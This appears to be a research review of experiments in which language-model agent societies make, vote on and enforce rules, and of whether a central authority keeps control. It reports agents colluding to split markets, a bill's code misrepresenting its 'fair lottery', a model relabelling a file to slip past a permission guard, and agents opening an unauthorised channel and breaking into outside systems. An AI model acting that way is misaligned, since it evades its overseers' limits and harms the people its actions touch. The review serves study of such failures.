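The gain of 22.5 points under abundance amounts to nine more surviving communities out of 40. Four of the nine came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose communities never survived without laws but survived four times out of five with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without. If lawmaking made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 3.5 per cent of the time. Correcting for Rehm's six comparisons raises that figure to 21 per cent, so the result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

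### Laws the agents drafted and then voted down

Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed four agents indefinitely, at exactly 28 units a round in total, but not five. A community of five with no reserves has to expel a member or let one starve.

In the 40 lawmaking runs under fatal scarcity, the agents proposed 118 bills whose previews named the members to be expelled, and passed two. Across all three levels of scarcity, they passed 35 per cent of bills to limit catches but only 1.6 per cent of bills that would expel a named member. Self-interest explains part of the low pass rate for expulsion bills. Under fatal scarcity, members voted for these bills 6 per cent of the time when they faced expulsion, but only 18 per cent of the time when they would have been spared.

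One of the two bills that passed produced the only surviving community in that condition. The bill expelled four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The author promised a "fair lottery" in a code comment, but, as Rehm notes, the code picked members by how long they had been active. The validating program could not detect this because it checked the bill's arithmetic, not whether the bill did what its author promised. The voters saw only the summary and the preview.

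Rehm concludes that the voting, rather than the drafting, stopped the agents from saving themselves. The evidence only partly supports this, because 91 of the 118 bills would have expelled at least two members at once, when expelling one would have been enough if the agents had acted before the stock ran down. Voters may have rejected those bills because the sacrifice was excessive.

A further 40 runs under fatal scarcity removed the vote. One agent, the "dictator", could enact any valid law alone, and the program would not let a law expel the dictator. Every expulsion bill became law, but only 15 per cent of communities survived. The outcome depended heavily on which model was dictator, with four of the six surviving communities running Qwen 3.5 122B and the other two Sonnet 4.5. The improvement over majority voting fell just short of statistical significance. Dictators also passed slightly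 fewer laws per run than majorities (3.27 against 3.73), so some communities may have failed because their dictator did too little. These runs are the closest that any of the five experiments came to testing a single delegated legislator.

Two other changes helped more, each raising survival to 27.5 per cent, or 11 communities. When the agents could reason at length before proposing and voting, all 11 surviving communities had expelled members. When the treasury started with 100 units, ten of the 11 surviving communities kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, but they were far more willing to do that than to expel anyone.

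### How the ballot changed the vote

Some expulsion laws take effect only if a crisis occurs. When the agents vote on such a law before the crisis, the preview lists nobody to be expelled. Rehm noticed that these laws passed more often and tested the effect directly, using one law from an earlier run and 2,382 separate ballots.

The law expelled any agent that could not catch enough once the stock fell below a threshold. When Rehm set the threshold so that the law would expel someone immediately, and the preview named that agent, 8.3 per cent of voters approved. When Rehm set it lower, so that any expulsion would come later, 54.7 per cent approved. Two-thirds of those voting on this second version mentioned the expulsion clause in their reasons, so they had not simply missed it. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions but left a large gap between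 them.

A follow-up tested the effects of anonymity and delay separately. When the preview listed an immediate expulsion of "1 agent", without naming the agent, the rule won 15 per cent of votes, so the delay mattered more than the anonymity. Agents that vote on one another's laws may therefore approve harsh rules whose effects are delayed, and whoever designs the ballot can influence which rules pass.

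Rehm also held one expulsion law constant and varied short notes added to the voters' instructions. Under fatal scarcity, 34 per cent of voters accepted their own expulsion without a note. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note telling agents to put their own survival first cut it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also praised agents who enact such laws and promised them a reward, so its effect can't be attributed to a sense of duty alone.

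The most interesting note for a designer required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning before any expulsion. The law met none of these requirements, and the note lowered approval of expelling another agent by 28 points. Telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive lowered it by only 10. These agents took a procedural norm seriously even though they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

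### Agents' amendments against an outside search

While Rehm compared agents that could make laws with agents that could not, *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared agents that write their own rules with agents that get their rules from an outside process. Six agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, played three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a public good, and trading. In each game, a program called the Overseer eliminated the weakest agent at regular intervals.

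The first condition had no constitution. In the second, the agents started with a blank one, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote. Niranjani and colleagues call this deliberation, although the agents voted without debating. In the third, an evolutionary search produced the constitution. A language model repeatedly altered candidate constitutions, a program tested each one in a simulated game, and the search built on those that scored best. The agents then played under the resulting constitution and could not change it.

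The score rose with productivity and survival and fell with conflict, with a practical maximum of about 0.6. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Game | No constitution | Agents' amendments | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public good | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Public good that loses value | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

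The evolved constitution clearly did best in the public goods and grid games. The agents' amendments did better than no constitution in the public goods game, but their advantage in the grid game could have been due to chance. In the trading game, no condition did reliably better than any other.

The order is reversed in the last row. In the usual public goods game, the group gets back 1.5 tokens for every token an agent contributes, so the evolved constitution requires every agent to contribute all ten tokens each round. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the return to 0.75 without changing the constitution. The group now lost tokens with every contribution, but the agents kept contributing because their rules required it. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new return and did best of the three. This fits Artikis and Sergot's argument for fixing rules in advance, which holds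 only while the designer can foresee the conditions.

The comparison favours the search because Niranjani and colleagues gave it the exact scoring formula and 30 rounds to test and improve candidates. The deliberating agents had neither advantage. The result shows only that an optimiser with a known target beats agents that have to work out what would help, not that outsiders write better rules in general.

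### Penalties that nobody applied

In the public goods game, an agent could spend a token to take three from another. Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that the evolved constitution called for doing this to anyone who contributed less than ten, whereas none of the 30 constitutions that the agents wrote for themselves called for an agent to punish another at its own expense. They infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members.

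Their own data suggest another reading, that the agents were willing to legislate sanctions but not to take on the work of applying them. Of those 30 constitutions, 29 contained penalties, such as a cut in an agent's share of resources, written as though some official would impose them. One constitution stated that the Overseer "applies the reduced penalty automatically", but neither the Overseer nor any other program did so. In this report's terms, the agents obliged one another to contribute and named a sanction, but gave nobody the power to recognise a violation.

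The punishment clause in the evolved constitution probably had less effect than its prominence suggests. Niranjani and colleagues define the conflict score in the public goods game as a measure of tokens spent on punishment, and it was zero in every run, so the clause could only have worked as a threat. The rule telling everyone to contribute ten tokens may have produced most of the constitution's effect by itself.

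The two rule-writing experiments gave agents different amounts of authority. A law in Rehm's fishery changed what other agents could catch as soon as it passed, while an amendment in these games changed only the text that agents read before acting, so it had an effect only if they followed it.

### Emergence World's first season

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) had agents run five towns for up to 15 days. Each town had ten agents with more than 120 tools for talking, working, voting and committing crimes. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed several. Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, lists the evolution of constitutions and governance among the things short tests cannot reveal.

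The towns began with a constitution and with laws against theft and the destruction of property, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*. Agents could propose further rules, which needed 70 per cent support, according to *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Agents could also report crimes at a police station, but the reports had no effect because the designers wanted to see how far agents would obey shared rules without enforcement.

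| Model in the town | Crimes recorded | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, after seven days |

The mixed town ended with three survivors. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the published logs and found that agents in Grok's town seem to have died from running out of energy, which they had to keep replenishing, and not from attacks. The logs do not support the headlines that described a society destroyed by crime. The criminals also gained nothing of value from their crimes. GPT-5-mini's town died out in the same way with almost no crime.

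Agents in the Claude town made 58 proposals, with an approval rate of 98 per cent, which Gizmodo describes as rubber-stamping. The proposals may have been good, but a vote among ten copies of one model is a weaker check than it looks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which agents running on the same model tended to decide alike, so many were likely to share one agent's mistake. The same concern applies to Rehm's fishery, where a single model cast all five votes.

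Akkil and colleagues ran each town only once, so the differences between models may be real or due to chance. A second Grok town might have lasted longer, and a second Claude town might have had crimes. The agents had the power to make rules, but nobody had the power to enforce them, so the season cannot show what enforcement would have changed.

### Adding enforcement to the town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested that. The original program is not public, so they built their own version from the released prompts, rules and logs. Each run had ten agents and 39 tools and lasted two or three simulated days. They used a Grok model throughout, as the hardest case. To give agents a reason to commit crimes, they made crime raise an agent's "Influence", which raised its pay. They completed 79 main runs in four studies and published their hypotheses before each study.

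Agents could report a crime they had suffered or seen. A program decided whether to accept the report as proven and, if it did, immediately sanctioned the offender. In one condition, the chance that the program accepted a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales begin legal action over similar crimes, for example 30 per cent for a punch. In another, every action left a signed entry in a record, and the program accepted any report that matched an entry. In a third, the system blocked the four crime tools, which is regimentation rather than enforcement. The table covers five runs of three days in each condition.

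| Condition | Crimes | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Proof at police rates | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Proof from the signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Crime tools refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Enforcement did not reduce crime here, mainly because agents had to walk to the police station to file a report and rarely did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore ran ten more two-day worlds in which agents could report from anywhere, and the agents reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 36 of 39 reports were proved, compared with 21 of 50 without it. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without.

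In these ten worlds, criminals went on to commit 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. As in Axelrod's simulations, enforcing a norm left the enforcer worse off, and no metanorm punished agents that did not report crimes.

### Did the sanctions fail, or were they too small?

One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the later worlds and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not change the sanctioned agents' behaviour, and suggest that language-model agents respond more to their instructions than to consequences. Anchor's instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated reports against it as more conflict.

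However, their own rough calculation offers a simpler explanation. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 Influence, and a proven report took away 210. If agents report a third of crimes and the record proves every report, the expected loss is about 0.33 × 210 = 69. If reports are instead proved at the police rate for intimidation, which is just under half, the expected loss is about 34. Both are less than the 80 gained. The sanction would have had to exceed about 242 with the record, or about 499 without it, to make intimidation unprofitable. An agent that cared only about Influence and calculated perfectly would therefore have kept offending too, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents ignored sanctions or considered them too small to outweigh the gain.

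The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it. They may have responded to the more certain proof, but their instructions also told them that the record always proved a reported crime, and that statement alone could have produced the difference.

In these studies, the designers delegated only part of detection. Agents could decide whether to report crimes, while a program judged cases and imposed sanctions. Even this limited delegation weakened the whole system, because two-thirds of crimes never reached the program.

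### A dishonest host

The final study in the series comes closer to delegated enforcement. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them, which included Anchor, host the platform. The host's program blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged reports. In some runs it worked honestly, and no crimes took place. In others it followed a script that exempted the host's agents, erased their crimes and filed false reports against the other agents.

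Under the dishonest host, Anchor committed 71 crimes in five runs. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports. When all three organisations kept copies of the record and the other two had to approve an action before it took effect, the same script produced no crimes and no false convictions.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that these counts follow from how the conditions were designed. They did not know in advance how the agents would respond to a corrupt judge, but expected them to give up on reporting or to strike back. Agents from the honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, though the rules allowed it. The complaints give a centre some reason to hope that governed agents will expose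 a bad enforcer, but the centre would have to read the complaints itself.

The series has other weaknesses. It used one model and short runs, and one agent committed most of the crimes. The three researchers also helped design the record system they were testing, although they published their code and data and reported every run.

### Firms under a constitution and firms under sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment in which sanctions changed how language-model agents behaved. It studied two firms that each decide how much of two products to make, with each product's price falling as the firms' combined output of it rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Competing firms normally make both products, but they can earn more if each specialises in one and leaves the other to its rival. Earlier research had found that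 language-model agents drift into dividing the market this way without being told to collude.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three conditions. The firms in the games ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed ones. In the first condition, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written constitution that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, they were subject to a "governance graph", a public document that lists each status a firm can have and what causes it to change status.

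A program called the Oracle checked the market for signs of collusion, such as heavy specialisation or both firms changing output together. A second program, the Controller, first warned an offending firm, then fined it and finally suspended it, and logged every step. Fines started at 35 per cent of the round's profit and rose to 100 per cent. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines.

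The design uses the same reasoning as the violation games described earlier. Collusion stops being profitable once the expected sanction equals the extra profit from it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the levels expected from competing firms.

| Condition | Average grade | Games with severe collusion |
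|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written constitution only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The governance graph lowered the average grade for all six pairings. The constitution made little difference overall, though pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 games, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the graph did not work by deterrence alone. Firms often broke the rules and changed course afterwards.

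Part of the improvement may come from how Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured it. The grades measured specialisation and concentration, which were also what the Oracle looked for, so a firm could learn to stay below the Oracle's thresholds and keep prices high some other way. Total profits did fall by about 16 per cent, but fines may account for some of that. Firms under the graph also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties and advice on recovering good standing. No condition gave firms the notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

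The designers of this market wrote the rules, adjusted them in trial runs and then had fixed programs apply them, so no agent held authority. The experiment provides good evidence that written prohibitions can fail where sanctions succeed, but little evidence about whether an agent could do the Oracle's job, which would include resisting a firm's attempts to persuade or bribe it.

### Why written rules worked in one game and not in another

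The constitution failed in the Cournot market, which seems to conflict with the result of the public goods game, where agents under the evolved constitution contributed almost everything they had and spent nothing on punishment. The difference may be how much interpretation each rule required. "Contribute 10 tokens" needs almost none, but a firm banned from dividing the market has to recognise that its profitable habit of specialising counts as a violation, even though it never discussed this with anyone. With the Oracle's notices, firms didn't have to make that judgment themselves. The two experiments also used different models and incentives, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

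The success of sanctions in the market is easier to reconcile with their apparent failure in the rebuilt town. The Oracle inspected the market every round without relying on reports, while two-thirds of the town's crimes went unreported. The market's fines could take a firm's whole profit for the round, but crime in the town remained profitable despite sanctions. The firms also had instructions to make money, which fines directly reduce, whereas Anchor had instructions to cause conflict.

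### Agents that judged and punished

Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise a few other experiments that gave agents more of the enforcement work or let them take it on. In a repeated donation game, the option of paying to punish others helped agents built on one model keep cooperating. In public goods games, reasoning models often stayed out of an institution that could sanction its members and left others to contribute, while some non-reasoning models joined it and cooperated. As in the metanorm simulations, some agents will enforce at their own expense, but a designer cannot rely on it.

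The closest example of an agent acting as judge comes from an Anthropic experiment on conflicts between Claude agents. The agents proposed and ran a tournament to compare their performance, and the losers stood down. No outside party had made the tournament binding, so its result counted only because the participants accepted it. But the eventual winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself. Oren and colleagues' model predicts similar behaviour from a self-interested legislator, which picks whichever rule leads the others to act in its favour.

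## Does delegation mean losing central control?

Central control can mean choosing the norms, knowing which norms are in force, securing the outcomes the centre cares about, or being able to take back authority it has granted. A centre can lose one of these and keep the others, so whether delegation means losing control depends on which of them it needs.

### Four kinds of control

Suppose a marketplace operator lets a council of sellers set shipping deadlines. The council publishes each deadline, parcels arrive on time, and the operator can dissolve the council whenever it likes. The operator has given up only the choice of these norms.

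Another operator writes every norm itself but has never consolidated years of amendments and repeals. Parcels still arrive on time, and the operator can change any rule or dismiss any official. But nobody at the marketplace could tell a seller which deadline applies to fragile goods.

In the market experiment with a written constitution, the designers lost control over outcomes even though they had delegated nothing. They had chosen the norms and knew exactly what they were, yet the firms colluded severely in 44 per cent of games.

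An operator could also publish good norms and appoint an honest enforcer, but keep no power to dismiss it. The system works while the enforcer stays honest, so the operator may not notice its loss of control until the enforcer starts taking bribes.

Outcomes are usually the reason for wanting the other three. The power to take authority back is the best safeguard, because a centre that has it can recover the choice of norms later. But the centre has to know what its delegates are doing to tell when to use that power. Choosing the norms is also a matter of degree. Rehm lists some decisions that remain even when agents write the laws: who may propose rules, which changes are permissible, how the group settles disagreements and what voters see. A centre can keep all of these and still let agents pick the rules.

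### The argument in seven steps

The case for thinking that delegation costs the centre its control runs as follows:

1. Open systems meet situations that nobody foresaw.
2. The centre cannot write norms for those situations in time.
3. So the centre must delegate norm-making.
4. Delegates may have aims that differ from the centre's.
5. A delegate's powers can reach the powers themselves, including its own.
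6. The centre cannot always check in advance what will result.
7. So the centre loses control.

Steps 1 to 3 already imply that the centre stops choosing some of the norms, since that is what delegating norm-making means. Steps 4 to 6 are meant to show the worse result that the centre also loses control over outcomes or the ability to take authority back. Each of these three steps can fail separately.

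### Could the centre write the norms itself?

A generally worded norm can cover situations its author didn't foresee, so the centre doesn't always need to amend it or write a new one. For example, "Ship within a reasonable time" still applies when a volcanic eruption grounds every courier. But somebody then has to decide what counts as reasonable, so general wording moves the decision from a legislator to a judge, who may also be a delegate.

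A more practical objection to the second premise is that the centre could revise its norms faster. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervision system that continuously monitors the agents, evaluates their behaviour against the current norms, and decides which norms to revise, based partly on whether the system is meeting its objectives. A centre with such a supervision system would not need to hand norm-making to the agents it governs. This involves no delegation if the revisions follow a fixed procedure, but if a language model chooses them, the centre has delegated norm-making to an agent of its own.

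Acting faster also doesn't help a centre that lacks the information it needs. In the vaccination example of Kampik and colleagues, a good schedule depends on when patients are free, but that information is held in several places and, for privacy reasons, nobody may pool it. Rules about who can swap appointments with whom may have to come from agents that can see some of that information. The second premise is therefore stronger as a claim about what the centre can know than about how fast it can act.

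Even so, the third step goes too far if it means that the centre must delegate without limits. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a case where an agent can change a rule within seconds, but only slightly. On a summer afternoon, an electricity grid's agent asks an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts and needs an answer within a minute. The building's ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C. An agent representing the tenants may raise the upper limit by up to one degree in return for compensation. The agents present cannot change a higher ceiling of 28°C, which can be amended only with notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

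A program called the verifier predicts the effect of each plan, with a margin of error of 1.2°C, and blocks any plan that might push the temperature above the ceiling. The building's first plan would bring the top floor to about 27.5°C, or 28.7°C with the margin, so the verifier blocks it. A second plan cools the building beforehand and peaks at 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin. The verifier approves it 47 seconds after the grid's request. The figures are illustrative and nobody has built the system, but the example shows how a centre can delegate the choice of a norm while limiting how bad the outcome can be.

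### Could the centre choose delegates without other aims?

Brafman and Tennenholtz's designer avoids the fourth premise by programming the agents that punish. This reply depends on the builder of an agent knowing what motivates it, and a recent objection is that builders of language models don't know this.

According to Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), researchers on normative multi-agent systems usually say a norm has emerged when a set share of the population adopts a behaviour through a mechanism specified in advance, such as learning or punishment. The required share ranges from 35 to 100 per cent, depending on the study. This definition is reasonable when the experimenter builds the agents, but with a language model, as with an animal, the researcher may not know the mechanism. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the definition cannot be used for language models,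 and propose looking for norms in the group's behaviour without assuming anything about the agents' psychology.

The objection concerns norms that emerge from interaction, so it leaves much of the theory of delegation intact. For example, an official's stamp counts as making a car ecological regardless of the official's internal workings. But the objection could undermine predictions about how agents will behave. A penalty calculated to stop a defender from taking bribes will work only if the defender weighs losses against gains as the calculation assumes.

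Anagnou and Salge use the word *stake* for anything an agent acts as though it cares about. Some of a language model's stakes come from its instructions. Others, which they call emulated stakes, arise unintentionally from its training. They cite an experiment in which models chose between product descriptions written by people and by language models, and preferred the models' work more often than human raters did. If a marketplace used such a model as a judge, the model might be biased towards sellers who use AI to write their listings. In another experiment they cite, models in simulated meetings followed the majority more often when votes were named than when they were secret. Five of the six models tested showed this kind of social conformity, which is a reason to have a panel of AI judges vote in secret.

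"Aims" is therefore too narrow for the fourth premise. A delegate can depart from what the centre wants because of a tendency it was never told to have and does not pursue as a plan. The centre can at least look for such tendencies. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and replaying a deployed system's logs with the agents unable to reward or punish one another. They add that the tests must measure actions, because a sanctioned agent may apologise, promise to change and carry on as before.

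### Do powers have to reach other powers?

In principle, the fifth premise is optional. A delegate can change powers only if the centre grants it a general power, and even then templates and fixed upper tiers can prevent it from changing the centre's own powers. For example, a centre can give a professor the power to set papers without risking its own power to dismiss the professor.

Agents in a running system can gain authority that no one granted them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for the gradual weakening of a constraint as agents summarise, delegate and use tools. In one of its examples, permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit a live system's settings as one agent passes the task to another. Each agent may seem compliant when examined alone, and the instructions may still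 contain the original restriction.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a related weakness. A language model plans a task involving a confidential file that belongs to an organisation, Alpha. A specialist at another organisation, Beta, offers the better result, but the file may go there only with approval or after authorised removal of the sensitive content. A "local" guard checks the file's current permission. In some scenarios, an ordinary operation such as relabelling the file changes that permission to "allowed", although the original restriction still applies.

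In 96 episodes of this kind, the local guard let 22 forbidden transfers through. A second guard, which traced each permission back to its origin and any authorised changes, let none through. The weakness was part of the local guard's design, but only some models used it, and DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 transfers. In one run, it relabelled the file after recognising that the policy blocked the better route, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole. The model had no power over permissions, but it could relabel files, and the local guard treated the label as the permission.

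Li and colleagues propose giving each constraint a signed record with a scope, a version and an expiry date, and checking every critical action against the current record and the delegated authority. They show that, under idealised assumptions, no critical action can then take effect without valid authority. The main ones are that every such action passes through the check and that the check correctly identifies what the action will do. The fifth premise is therefore false of a system that keeps a reliable record of authority and checks it before every critical action, but may well be true of one that relies on agents to remember their limits.

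### How hard is it to check norms in advance?

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) treat the sixth premise most exactly, in *Normative Multiagent Systems*. In their model, a norm forbids certain combinations of actions in certain states of the system. A *static* normative system always forbids the same combinations in the same state. A *dynamic* one also has normative states, such as peacetime and wartime, and a rule for moving between them, so what it forbids can change even when the agents' surroundings look the same.

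The difference matters when, for example, a producer makes one item at a time, two consumers keep asking for it, and the designer wants every request to succeed eventually. A static norm against serving one particular consumer whenever both are waiting leaves that consumer waiting forever, whichever one it names. With no norm, the producer can serve the same consumer every time. A dynamic system solves this by making the consumers take turns.

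*Norm synthesis* is the problem of deciding whether some normative system would achieve a given objective. For static systems it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For dynamic systems, Huang and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-complete. A program can always find the answer, but its worst-case running time must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. The norms may also need exponentially many normative states.

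This result is less damaging to central control than it seems to be, because it concerns synthesis, which means finding norms from scratch. A centre that supervises a delegate needs to check whether the delegate's norms achieve the objective. Huang and colleagues define this as a separate problem, *verification*. For the kind of objective they use, standard methods solve it in time proportional to the length of the objective multiplied by the combined size of the system and its norms. The delegate therefore has the harder job, and the centre could ask it to submit its norms for checking before they take effect.

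Large systems are hard to check. Twenty agents that can each be in ten states have 10²⁰ joint states, too many to list one by one, although software can sometimes treat many of them together. Huang and colleagues treat norms as hard constraints that agents cannot break, and leave breakable norms to future work, so a successful check shows only what will happen if every agent obeys. The check requires an accurate model of what the agents can do. Predicting what they would do if they could disobey also requires a model of their motives, and Anagnou and Salge doubt that anyone has one for language models.

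*Norm recognition* concerns an agent that joins a running system. The newcomer knows that one of several possible normative systems applies but sees only part of what happens. Huang and colleagues distinguish two questions:

- Will the newcomer eventually work out which norms apply, however it behaves? A program can answer this in *polynomial time*, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
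- Is there anything the newcomer could do that would reveal the norms? This is PSPACE-complete. A program can answer it with a manageable amount of memory, but no known method is fast in every case.

Suppose the newcomer wants to know whether a producer serves consumers in a fixed rotation or in the order they asked. If every consumer asks again as soon as it has been served, both rules produce the same sequence, so the newcomer cannot tell which applies by watching. If the newcomer can cancel its request and ask again, it can tell the rules apart, because they would then serve it at different points in the sequence.

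Like the newcomer, a centre can end up not knowing the norms, although Huang and colleagues do not discuss this. It can keep track of written norms through a public record, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did for their market. But that record does not show which norms a judge follows in practice. If a judge always excuses sellers with high ratings, the centre may have to submit test cases to find out, much as the newcomer cancels its request.

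Where the centre cannot obtain proof, it can experiment. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the agents and the task the same and changes only the rule that allocates consequences among the agents, so any difference in behaviour comes from the rule. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) turns seven historical political institutions into structures for groups of language-model agents and finds that the structure strongly affects performance. Such trials can expose a bad arrangement before launch, but their results may not hold for groups of a different size. Anagnou and Salge cite simulations in which small groups settled on different words in different runs, whereas groups above a certain size always settled on the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

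The sixth premise is therefore true, but it applies as much to the centre's own norms as to a delegate's. For example, the designers of the Cournot market did not foresee that their constitution would fail. To show that delegation makes outcomes less secure, the argument would have to compare a delegate's norms with those the centre would have written, and steps 1 to 6 do not make that comparison.

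### Entrenchment and capture

A centre is more likely to lose control gradually than in a single event, which is how the seven steps present it. Several papers from 2026 describe how gradual loss might happen, treating the safety of groups of AI agents as a problem of institutional design.

A delegate can become entrenched even when its power is revocable. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, considers a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents. Giving editorial authority to agents with a good record can concentrate power among established evaluators if they decide what counts as a good record. Törnberg recommends recording the reasons for decisions and allowing appeals to someone independent. The journal's operator could still dismiss every editor, but the longer the same agents have run the journal, the more the operator would lose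 by dismissing them. If it would lose too much, the power to dismiss them gives it little control.

Informal habits also become harder to change over time. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that institutions are easiest to design before a society's patterns have set. Ruan divided the institutions an agent society would need into 64 functions and looked for them in OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents. At most 19 per cent were present, mostly as technical infrastructure. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of human societies, so the figure's relevance depends on whether agents need the same institutions.

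Entrenchment, which makes a rule hard to amend, can also protect central control. Ghoroghi proposes that designers decide how hard each rule should be to amend. A rule should be hard to amend if the worst harm that the parties present could do to others by changing it exceeds the worst harm from being unable to change it. The temperature ceiling meets this test because it protects occupants who have no agent in the negotiation. A shipping deadline probably doesn't, since buyers and sellers can both take part in changing it.

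Capture needs several agents that gain from the same change. Subjects 3 and 5 in Artikis's example lowered the majority required for new rules and then passed one that suited them. Persuasion can also build a coalition among agents that had no common interest at first. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), AI agents run simulated farms and revise their own written principles after each round. Deviant agents won others over to their outlook through message boards and visible successes. The paper compares one failure to a company whose rules still sound public-spirited while competition makes profit and growth the real test of every decision.

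Agents can also cooperate to escape norms without changing them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses the term *norm avoidance* for deliberately creating the conditions for an exception to a norm. For example, if a seller's deadline lapses when the courier rejects a parcel, the seller might mislabel parcels to get them rejected. The thesis proposes training methods that discourage a single agent from doing this. It also warns that two agents might create exceptions for each other, which those methods do not cover.

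The usual protection is to separate the jobs, as AgentCity does. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a similar division into three independent branches. This makes it harder for one agent to capture the system, but it helps much less against a coalition with members in every branch. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical case, and works for the foundation developing the blockchain it would run on.

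### Conflicting norms and drift that nobody sees

Valid norms from different delegates can conflict, as the two professors' norms did, and the central authority may then lose control of the result. Kampik and colleagues' vaccination centre may have to combine policies that disagree about who is eligible. If no rule ranks the policies, the agent that books the appointments decides which one prevails, and so gains some of a legislator's power, though nobody meant to give it any. Ghoroghi's verifier explicitly ranks entrenched rules above ordinary ones, but Ghoroghi leaves open how to justify such rankings.

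Drift is harder to handle because the usual measures can miss it. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) defines a case in which the probability that the system as a whole violates a norm stays above a small threshold, even though no individual agent's policy contains the violation. For example, if every seller ships just before the deadline, the couriers may be overwhelmed and deliver everything late. An audit of each seller individually would find nothing wrong.

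A low violation count can also hide differences between systems. Abdullah X compared a detailed written rule with the guard that traced permissions to their origin. Both ended with no violations in 384 episodes. Under the written rule the model never attempted a violation, but the guard had to block attempts in 51 episodes. A centre that saw only the final count would not know that the second system depended entirely on the guard. Only one model made decisions in these episodes, so they don't show how either arrangement would withstand a coalition.

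Some enforcement errors can't be detected from outcomes. If Ghoroghi's verifier wrongly permits a plan, thermometers will show that the room overheated, but nobody can measure what would have happened under a plan it wrongly refused. Ghoroghi suggests replaying refused plans on a more accurate model and letting people hear appeals. Without such checks, a centre that audits only the actions its enforcer allowed could fail to notice the enforcer growing steadily stricter.

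### What it costs to keep control

Agents can make norms even when nobody has delegated that authority to them. Törnberg reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation during internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised channel for communication. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face's systems to learn about the tests. Nobody had granted these agents any authority over one another. A central authority that delegates nothing may have no record of the rules its agents follow, whereas formal delegation at least gives it a grant that it can inspect and revoke.

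Törnberg would keep humans in charge of an institution's purposes and the risks it may take, and let agents decide how to pursue those purposes. Humans would give up much of their choice of norms in exchange for a better chance of securing the outcomes they want. Törnberg wants to test this proposal by running matched groups of agents under different rules. One planned setting is MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that Törnberg designed and operates. It has a public log of decisions and a constitution that software can read, with a record of each version.

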